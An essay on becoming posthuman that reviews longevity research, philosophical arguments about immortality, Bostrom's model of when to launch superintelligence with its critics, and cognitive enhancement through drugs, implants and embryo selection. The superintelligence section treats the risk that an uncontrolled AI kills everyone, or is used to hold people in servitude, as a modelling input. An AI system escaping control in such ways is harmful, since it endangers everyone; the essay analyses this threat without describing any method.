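Researchers can clearly extend lifespan in animals. Mair describes how worms, flies and mice live longer, and develop cancer and heart disease later, when fed 20% or 30% fewer calories. Switching off a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues from such results that no animal has a fixed maximum lifespan, and that ours looks fixed only because doctors treat diseases one at a time and do not treat ageing itself.

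Drugs lengthen life in mice too. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that rapamycin, an immune suppressant taken by transplant patients, did so even when mice started on it at 20 months, which is late middle age or older for a mouse. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In 2024 Anissa Widjaja and colleagues blocked an inflammatory protein, interleukin-11, in older mice and extended their median lifespan by about a quarter. In 2025 Gkioni and colleagues combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib, and their mice lived about 30% longer.

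If a drug did the same for people, median lifespan in the simplified population would rise from 82 to about 106, nearly as much as if nine in ten deaths were prevented. The real gain would probably be smaller, because mice live for two or three years and mostly die of cancer, and people already age far more slowly. Eating less is the best-tested method, but two long studies of rhesus monkeys reached different conclusions about whether it lengthened their lives. No trial has shown that any drug slows ageing as a whole in humans.

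Living 30% longer would still leave people far from posthuman. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) recalls a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair tried to reassure Leon Kass that only a modest extension, of perhaps 30%, was achievable. Kass answered that modest successes tend to lead to much larger ones, and de Grey, who favours extreme life extension, thought he was right. De Grey's "escape velocity" is the point at which treatments improve faster than their users age, so that a 60-year-old who gains 25 years may live to receive a treatment that gives her another 30. This could happen, but only if each new treatment works on the damage the last one left and arrives in time. Arriving in time may be the harder condition to meet, given how long clinical trials take.

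*Partial reprogramming* is the most ambitious method to reach human trials. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to turn adult cells back into something like embryonic ones. A fully reprogrammed nerve cell no longer works as a nerve cell, so researchers switch the genes on only briefly, or use fewer of them, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type. The main danger is that some cells will become cancerous.

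In April 2026, an ophthalmologist in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). ER-100 uses a virus to carry three of Yamanaka's genes into the cells that form the nerve. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn them off. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that Sinclair's laboratory had restored vision in mice with the same genes in 2020, and that Life Biosciences, the company behind the trial, had seen no serious harm in rodents or monkeys.

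The company released its first human results in October. Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* describes three patients who each had one injection and took doxycycline for 56 days. None had a serious adverse event, and the trial has moved on to a dose three times as high. In two of the patients, at least 28% of the points on a standard visual field test improved by more than four decibels. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, calls these early signs of improved vision, which seems fair. But patients often do better on such tests with practice, and the trial has no untreated comparison group. The safety result is more useful, although 56 days is too short to rule out cancer.

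Success in the eye wouldn't show that the method can extend life, because the eye is small and fairly isolated, and a tumour there is less likely to kill. Ledford quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that whole-body rejuvenation is a hope for "someday". In mice, the evidence for longer life is thin but interesting. In 2024 Carolina Macip and colleagues gave the same three genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. Treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, against about 9 for the others. That doubled their remaining time but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, doubts that reprogramming could ever let people live as long as they like, because the parts of a body depend on one another so closely that changing them all without serious side effects would be extremely hard. That is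 a good reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that the problem has no solution, since it doesn't identify any step that can't be done.

### What people say they want

In 2014 the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel published an essay called "Why I Hope to Die at 75". He argued, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, that physical and mental decline after that age makes life a burden to old people and those who love them. Many people seem to agree. Surveys that don't mention health tend to measure how people feel about frailty.

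How long people say they want to live depends on how they are asked. In a survey by Cohen and Langer, which Bostrom discusses in his paper on becoming posthuman, respondents were asked how long they would like to live, given what they expected old age to be like. Only 27% chose 100 or more. When the same people were then asked to imagine that they could live to 100 if they exercised, watched their diet, avoided stress and gave up smoking and alcohol, 64% said it would be worth it. Oddly, more people wanted a long life when it came with restrictions. Bostrom suspects that people took the first question as a chance to show that they had come to terms with death, and the second as a practical choice. A simpler explanation is that a regime of diet and exercise suggests a healthy centenarian, while the first question suggests a frail one. Either way, the 27% is poor evidence that people would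 refuse a long healthspan.

Later surveys asked about longer lives:

- The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38% said yes and 56% said no, but 68% thought that most other people would want them.
- Yael Donner and colleagues, in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), surveyed 1,000 people and guaranteed them lasting mental and physical health. More than seven in ten then wanted to live to 120 or longer.
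- Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey, in *Who wants to live forever?* (2021), asked 911 American adults of different ages about a treatment that would let them live for ever. A third would take it, 42% would not, and a quarter were unsure.

People appear much more willing to live longer if they are promised good health, though the surveys' samples and wording differ too much for an exact comparison. They also seem more reluctant to live for ever than to live to 120. All three surveys are American, and none offered a real treatment. Bostrom guesses that most people who turn down a longer life in a survey would accept a pill that reliably provided one.

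Bostrom also thinks the old are better judges than the young of whether life at their age is worth having. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Their relatives and other representatives had expected them to give up far more. He admits that people close to death may cling to life out of irrational fear, which would weaken this evidence. The study still counts against young people's confidence that they won't want to be 95, though it provides little evidence about whether people would want to live for centuries.

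### Elina Makropulos

People might want the first few centuries and come to hate the rest. The best-known argument for this is Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

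Williams thought death is bad for a person while she has *categorical* desires, because it prevents her from satisfying them. These are desires that give her a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He distinguished them from desires that depend on being alive, such as wanting to be free of pain for as long as one lives. He thought an endless life would eventually use up a person's categorical desires.

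Williams's argument is a dilemma. If Elina's character stays fixed, only so many kinds of experience can matter to her, and given enough time she will have had them all. If her character changes enough to give her new reasons to live, the later woman's life may not be what the earlier one hoped for when she took the elixir. Williams required that an endless life be hers and that it be suitably connected to the aims she has now. He thought no endless life could meet both requirements and stay interesting.

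John Martin Fischer replied to the first half of Williams's argument in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). Some pleasures are *self-exhausting*, like climbing a mountain once to prove that you can. Others, such as music, good food, sex, prayer and the company of friends, are *repeatable*, and people return to them for decades without wanting them any less, provided they space them out. A life with a varied supply of repeatable pleasures need not become boring just because it goes on. Fischer also thought Williams's standard was too high, since people find ordinary lives worth living despite plenty of boredom.

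A follower of Williams could say that a good dinner makes life pleasant without giving anyone a reason to live. That is probably true for some people, but many old people with no great projects left want to see another spring, and it would be strange to deny that this is a reason. Fischer's reply refutes the claim that someone with a fixed character *must* run out of reasons to live. It doesn't show that everyone would be content, and a person who cares only about achievements might well end up like Elina.

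Elina's case is also weaker evidence than it looks. She has spent three centuries as the only one of her kind, outliving everybody she loved. Her coldness could come from that as easily as from having seen everything, and it might not affect people whose friends lived as long as they did. The little evidence on age and boredom goes against Williams's view. Bostrom cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which satisfaction with life rose slightly from the twenties to the eighties. In another study, of people aged 70 to 103, the older participants had fewer pleasant feelings because their health was worse. Once the researchers allowed for health, older participants had more pleasant feelings than younger ones.

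The second half of the dilemma seems to prove too much. Few people at 80 want what they wanted at 15, yet most 15-year-olds have good reason to hope to reach 80. People accept such changes when they happen gradually and for reasons that make sense at the time. But Williams's worry gets stronger with time, because over a thousand years the changes might be far greater and memories of the early centuries might be gone. How much the worry matters depends on what makes someone the same person, a separate problem.

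Bostrom answers differently, arguing that a long healthspan is a capacity people can stop using. Someone who doubts that she would want to live past 80 could still want the ability to, since she could decide at 80, or at 300, that she had had enough, as Elina did when she refused the second dose. This is a good reply to anyone who would deny people longer lives because they might get bored, but it is less convincing as a promise that the option could only be good for them. Today nobody has to choose when to die of old age. People who didn't age would have to decide to die or wait for an accident, and if they chose to die, their families would know. Some might go on living for centuries because they couldn't face that choice.

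### Scheffler and the need for a limit

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler raises an objection that giving people the right to opt out would not resolve. He argues that nearly everything people value takes its meaning from the fact that they will die. We think of lives as having stages, each with its own tasks and rewards. We understand health, safety and courage in relation to illness and danger. Because time is scarce, we have to choose what to do with it, which is much of what it means to treat one thing as more important than another. Beings who could not die would lack all this, so it is a mistake to imagine them as ourselves with more time. Scheffler still thinks it is reasonable to fear death and that each of us may have good reason to want to die later, but he holds that we need to die at some point.

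Parts of this are doubtful even for true immortals. Pain would still be bad for them, and so would losing a friend, since friends can leave without dying. They would also have to choose between opportunities, because many don't last. A parent who misses a daughter's childhood can't have it back, however long they both live. Scheffler is more convincing about danger and courage, which are hard to make sense of for a being that nothing could kill.

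But people who didn't age would not be immortal in his sense. At a hazard of 0.0007 a year, half of them would die within a thousand years and all would die eventually, without knowing in advance when. They could still be brave, since they would have more to lose than we do, and their time would still be limited, though less scarce than ours. Scheffler's argument about the stages of life does apply to them. A healthy 400-year-old with perhaps 1,400 years ahead of her would be neither young nor old in the current sense. She would have no familiar timetable for when to work, marry, have children or stop, so she and her contemporaries would have to invent one or learn to live without one.

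## Longer lives and the timing of superintelligence

If superintelligence could end ageing, people who die shortly before it arrives would miss the chance to live for centuries. But a superintelligence that its makers failed to control might kill everyone, and delaying it for more safety research could make that less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tried to work out how long people now alive should want to wait. He often found that they should want to wait only a few years or not at all, which shocked some of his admirers.

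The paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone now alive will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, whereas other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

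His calculations use a *person-affecting view*, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people, in this case those already alive. An *impersonal view* also counts the value of lives that may or may not come to exist. Most of the dispute is about which view to use.

### When launching raises life expectancy

In the simplest version, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, ageing ends and the average rises to 1,400. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

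The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

where:

- *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone;
- *m*₀ is the yearly mortality hazard without superintelligence, here 1/40, or 0.025;
- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, here 1/1,400, or about 0.0007;
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch.

The formula works because someone with a constant hazard *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years.

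The 97% figure assumes that superintelligence ends ageing. If it added only 20 years, taking people from 40 remaining years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it halved the risk of death at every age, which would add about eight years, the threshold would be about 17%. These figures would be higher if life also got better. If people gained 20 years and life became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

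### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls exponentially at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Waiting a little longer reduces the risk *p* at a rate of *rp*. It also gives people a little more ordinary life, which is worth *m*₁ if the full 1,400 years are worth 1. Meanwhile, people are dying at a rate of *m*₀, and a share 1 − *p* of them would have survived a launch. The benefits and costs of waiting balance when *rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

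*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already lower than this, the model recommends launching immediately.

If the risk starts at 50% and *r* is 0.1, the launch threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, and the risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. The table shows what would happen if people launched earlier or later.

| Years waited | Risk at launch | People now alive who survive until launch | Chance of reaching the long life | Life expectancy (years) |
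|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 9.5 | 19% | 79% | 64% | 899 |
| 20 | 7% | 61% | 57% | 807 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 47% | 46% | 666 |
| 50 | 0.3% | 29% | 29% | 428 |

In the model, waiting 50 years makes launching superintelligence almost safe, but most of the people the model counts have died by then. The model gives no weight to people born in the meantime.

In the model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour launching early. If the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 3.9 years when it falls by 50% a year, because the safety work is finished sooner. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk starts at 99% and never falls, it is best never to launch.

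### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

These results assume that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of undiscounted life, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. This lowers the threshold for launching now instead of never from 97% to 44%, so the most startling number in the paper comes largely from giving distant centuries full weight.

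He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner. This assumption can reverse the effect of discounting, since impatient people don't want to wait for a much better life.

Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, so ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. He represents this by valuing a lifespan *L* in proportion to *L*^0.74, a curve based on health-economics research. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify a 50% chance of death.

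The table adds these assumptions one at a time, starting from a risk of 50%.

| Assumptions | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All life-years count equally | 9.4 years | none |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years | none |
| Also, diminishing returns | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The recommendations are fairly stable when safety research makes good progress, but when progress is slow they vary from launching now to waiting for decades. The model can't be used to set a launch date because nobody knows how high the risk is or how quickly safety research will reduce it. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

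He puts more weight on a strategy that emerges when the rate of safety progress varies, which is to develop the capability quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before using it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Researchers can probably learn most about a dangerous system when they have it to study but nobody has yet deployed it widely. In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 5% a year during that time. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work towards less careful developers or become a permanent ban.

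### If medicine slows ageing first

Life extension achieved without superintelligence would be a reason to wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. If people had 100 years left instead of 40, *m*₀ would be 0.01. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, the launch threshold would then fall from 19% to about 8%, and the best wait would rise from nine and a half years to about 18. If medicine alone brought *m*₀ down to *m*₁, the threshold would be zero, and people would have no reason to accept any risk for a longer life, although they might still accept some for a better one.

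Bostrom imagines that people don't yet have treatments for aging but become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, even though he admits they could change the answer considerably. This is a serious gap, because the paper models eight scenarios for safety research and could have included some for medicine. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said it had been slow so far and that treatments might be too expensive to have much effect worldwide. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he took as another reason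 for any pause to come late.

### "Astronomical Waste" and the impersonal view

Bostrom had taken an impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that every delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of what the future could contain, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

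A small change to the timing model shows why the two views lead to different launch times. On the person-affecting view, the harm from waiting is that about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. On the impersonal view, new people replace those who die, so the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is *k* per year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *k*/(*k* + *r*). With *k* at 0.1% and *r* still at 0.1, the threshold is about 1%, and reaching it from a risk of 50% would take 39 years instead of nine and a half. If *k* were 1%, the threshold would be 9% and the wait about 17 years. A very long delay is therefore not always best on the impersonal view, because waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the total danger.

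Philosophers disagree about whether a person-affecting view is defensible. Many have considered the non-identity problem the most serious objection, according to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*. Suppose someone can create either a person with a barely good life or a different person with a wonderful one. Narrow person-affecting views permit the first choice, because it doesn't make the person with the barely good life worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people find this hard to accept, but a growing number of philosophers do accept it, and others have developed wider person-affecting views to avoid it.

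A person can also care about both present and future people. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. Those willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6% instead of 19%. Life expectancy changes little around the best launch date, so a small concern for future people can justify a much longer delay. This is a stronger criticism than simply rejecting the person-affecting view, because even a slight departure from that view changes the answer.

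### What people want besides longer lives

People now alive care about more than their own future years. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out that they also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had discussed concern for relatives in the paper. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but the young might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand their world by explaining things better. He conceded that the wish for the world to survive needed a separate analysis, which he had planned but left out.

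Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered this omission fatal. He said that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations large debts. These examples show that governments give future people less weight, but the model gives them none, as Habryka pointed out.

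In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes a similar complaint and adds one about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom says nothing about this. Kulveit likewise objects that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replies that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the real decision would probably not come from an ideally legitimate process.

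That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with heart surgery still fails. Heart patients risk only their own lives and can refuse the operation. If a company or a government launches superintelligence, people who would have refused face the same danger as everyone else. They may also have very different reasons for refusing. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and *r* at 0.1, someone with ten years left should want to launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and more to gain.

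Bostrom's argument assumes that those people would receive the treatments. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours. If 1% of people received them, the average would rise from 40 years to nearly 54. Under the model, launching now would then be better than never launching at any risk below 25%, even though the other 99% would face that risk without any benefit. Bostrom mentions that the benefits might be unequal but leaves the question outside the paper's scope. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. The commenter cousin_it thought that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is possible, the model's risk thresholds are too high, because a failed launch could be worse than death.

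### What the paper does not claim

Bostrom says the paper shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He treats the person-affecting view as one element of a more plausible ethical view, rather than the whole truth about ethics, and thinks it is worth finding out what each element implies. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he sets aside several issues he considers important, including the moral status of digital minds.

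Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom retreat to a modest claim whenever someone challenges the bold one, and he has nightmares about policymakers reading the paper. Kulveit also expected people to cite it as a general argument for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The paper's wording makes this more likely, because Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence in a concluding sentence that doesn't mention that the comparison leaves out everyone not yet born.

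## Cognition and emotion: raising mental capacities beyond the human range

Cognition and emotion, the other two capacities in Bostrom's definition of a posthuman, are harder to measure than lifespan. Most research on raising cognition uses IQ, which ranks people rather than measuring an amount of intelligence. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so someone with a score of 130 ranks above about 98% of people but isn't 30% more intelligent than average. If scores followed a bell curve all the way up, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. Bostrom's cognitive marker for a posthuman condition is 30 points above that maximum, so it would be about 225.

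No existing test can measure such a score, and some transhumanists reject IQ itself. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (2026), David Pearce calls it pseudoscience because he thinks general intelligence depends on the whole mind. IQ is still useful for roughly comparing how much different methods might raise intelligence.

### Drugs and implants

Stimulants do little for healthy people's cognition. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults in 2020 and found that modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug for attention disorders, by 0.21. Those gains would be about two and three points on an IQ scale. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. An extra year of school probably works as well or better, since Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that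 it raises IQ by one to five points.

Stimulants may also increase effort more than ability. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers a puzzle that involved choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and moved more items around but chose items less well. Those who did best on a placebo tended to fall below average on a stimulant.

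Researchers have mostly used brain-computer interfaces to restore lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a paralysed woman at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the brain activity of epilepsy patients as they formed memories, then stimulated their brains with similar patterns. The patients' recall improved by about 35%, but many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so this doesn't show that the method could take a healthy person beyond the human range.

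Pearce expects that people with implanted chips will eventually do everything AI can do and much more. A fast connection alone probably wouldn't be enough. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2025 that people think and act at about ten bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion. If that is right, the bottleneck is inside the brain, and an implant that only delivered information faster would be little better than a good screen. An implant would have to take part in a person's thinking closely enough for her to understand its answers before it could give her a posthuman mind.

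### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from, and companies now sell predictions of how intelligent each one would become. A laboratory reads an embryo's DNA from a few cells and adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to produce a *polygenic score*. One company, Nucleus Genomics, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

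Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much parents could gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = *i* × *σ*

where:

- *i* is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations (1.54 for ten draws);
- *σ* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos.

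*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes an estimate in which the standard deviation among embryos is 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos therefore gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

If a genetic score's correlation with IQ is *r*, the IQs it predicts for siblings have a standard deviation of 15*r*/√2 points, because the variance of scores within a family is half that in the whole population. A standard deviation of 7.5 points therefore requires a score that explains half the variance in IQ. Researchers should measure *r* by comparing siblings, because in the general population children with high scores tend to grow up in more favourable homes, which makes the scores look more accurate than they would be for choosing between embryos.

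The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that even a perfect polygenic score of the usual kind could account for only 14% of differences in IQ, and that published scores account for 4.9%. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the ceiling at 33% or more. Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, tested its own on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States. It estimated a correlation (*r*) of about 0.45, which means the score accounts for 20% of differences.

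The table shows what each of these figures implies, in IQ points.

| Predictor | Share of differences predicted | Spread among siblings | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 4.9% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Herasight's score | 20% | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Gwern's lower ceiling | 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
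| Ideal predictor | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Herasight's score seems to exceed Gusev's ceiling because the company corrected for measurement error in the tests. The British volunteers took a quiz of only 13 questions, on which repeat scores correlate at about 0.6. Without the correction, *r* among the British siblings was 0.355, and the gain from ten embryos would be 5.8 points, just below the ceiling. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability rather than her score on a short quiz. But the corrected gain is larger than any the company observed directly, and outsiders can't fully check the score because Herasight keeps its method secret.

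Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This must be the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, because a gain of 14.3 points over the average embryo would require a score that accounted for more than three quarters of all differences in IQ. Choosing the embryo with the highest prediction would gain half that, about seven points, over a random choice, which is close to Herasight's figure.

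Even this gain is only an average. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 11 points, a child chosen from ten embryos using Herasight's score would outscore a randomly picked sibling about 70% of the time. Height is easier to predict than IQ, but Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a test on 28 families in which the child predicted to be tallest actually was in only seven. In five families, that child was shorter than the family average.

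Gusev also thinks ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number. Parents have other priorities too, and in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most don't just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If parents gave equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait, the IQ gain would be about 5.2 points instead of 7.3.

### What it would take to leave the human range

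Embryo selection can't take a child far beyond the human range, because it only picks a child that the same parents could have had by luck. Choosing from more embryos doesn't help much. Even with an ideal predictor, selecting the best of 1,000 embryos would add 24 IQ points, and a gain of 125 points would take more than 10^60 embryos.

Shulman and Bostrom expected larger changes from combining selection with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. In *iterated embryo selection*, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round would take six months or less, and nobody would have to be born between rounds. If every round gained 11.5 points, 11 rounds would add 125 points in under six years. With Herasight's score, the same gain would take 18 rounds, or about nine years. These are minimum times, because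 embryos would differ less as the favourable variants became common.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), from an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that iterated selection might be the only way, apart from running a copy of a brain on a computer, to raise human intelligence enough to substantially change the odds of developing AI safely. Iterated selection depends on making working eggs and sperm from human stem cells, and researchers have managed the equivalent in mice. It would also cause inbreeding unless the laboratory started with many donors or used some of the selection to remove harmful variants. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which many parents would dislike.

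A simple model shows why there might be so much room for improvement. Suppose IQ depended equally on 10,000 points in the genome, everyone had two copies of each, and each copy had an even chance of being the better version. A person's genetic score would then be like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses. The average would be 10,000, and the luckiest of eight billion people would score about 10,450, so about 9,550 of that person's 20,000 copies would still be the worse version.

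The model assumes that the effects keep adding up, which nobody has tested this far from the average. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that they add up within the present range, and that people whose scores were three standard deviations above average had an advantage of one to two standard deviations in ability and education. A Herasight score would have to be nearly 19 standard deviations above average to predict a gain of 125 points. Farmers have bred chickens far larger than their ancestors, but many of those birds have weak legs and failing hearts, and a brain pushed as far from the average might have problems too.

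Gene editing could introduce variants that neither parent has, but the common variants with the largest known effects add only about half an IQ point each. A gain of 125 points would therefore take 250 successful edits, even if enough variants had effects that large. Scientists often know only roughly where in the DNA such a variant lies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to alter only one gene, but did not produce the exact mutation he intended.

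### The evolutionary optimality challenge

If greater intelligence would be useful, we might expect people to have evolved it already. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose testing any enhancement by asking why we have not already evolved to have it, which they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. If nobody can give a plausible answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

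Some enhancements that would have harmed our ancestors might benefit people today because conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden for hunter-gatherers who were often short of food. A baby with a larger head was also more likely to die at birth, along with its mother. Now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans, a modest increase in brain growth might do more good than harm. This argument doesn't support every enhancement equally. A drug that cuts the need for sleep might still do harm, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand its other functions.

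Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which is not the same as what people value. Many people value contraception, for example, though it reduces the number of children they have. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Someone who spared defeated enemies and helped strangers might have left fewer descendants, but those are good reasons to want more compassionate neighbours.

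The third is that evolution could not produce the trait. No animal can grow a titanium skeleton, because cells can't make solid metal. The human appendix may have persisted because a slightly smaller one is more likely to become infected, so natural selection couldn't remove it in small steps, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once. Evolution can also be too slow. If a mutation raises reproductive success by 0.1%, it takes about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

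Passing the test removes only one reason for expecting an enhancement to fail. The answers also support small changes better than large ones. Plentiful food might justify a brain that uses slightly more energy, but it is little evidence for one that needs ten times as much. Embryo selection is easier to justify, because people already live with the variants it favours and parents can see how those people turn out. With iterated selection, such evidence could support only the first few rounds.

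### The hedonic set point

Higher intelligence doesn't seem to make people much happier. When Herasight compared siblings, those with higher scores had more education and rated their health better, but there was no detectable difference in happiness. The sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect. Making a population much happier would probably require changing mood directly.

People tend to return to a usual level of happiness, their *hedonic set point*, after good and bad events. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues reported that 22 lottery winners were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday things. Twenty-nine people paralysed in accidents were less happy than both groups, but still rated their happiness above the middle of the scale.

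Twin studies suggest that genes account for much of the difference in people's happiness set points. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated in 1996 that genes explain about half of the differences in well-being at any one time, and about 80% of the differences in its stable part. Meike Bartels pooled many twin studies in 2015 and got a lower figure for well-being, 36%, but didn't separate out the stable part. These percentages describe differences between people in a particular population, not how much of any one person's happiness is fixed by genes.

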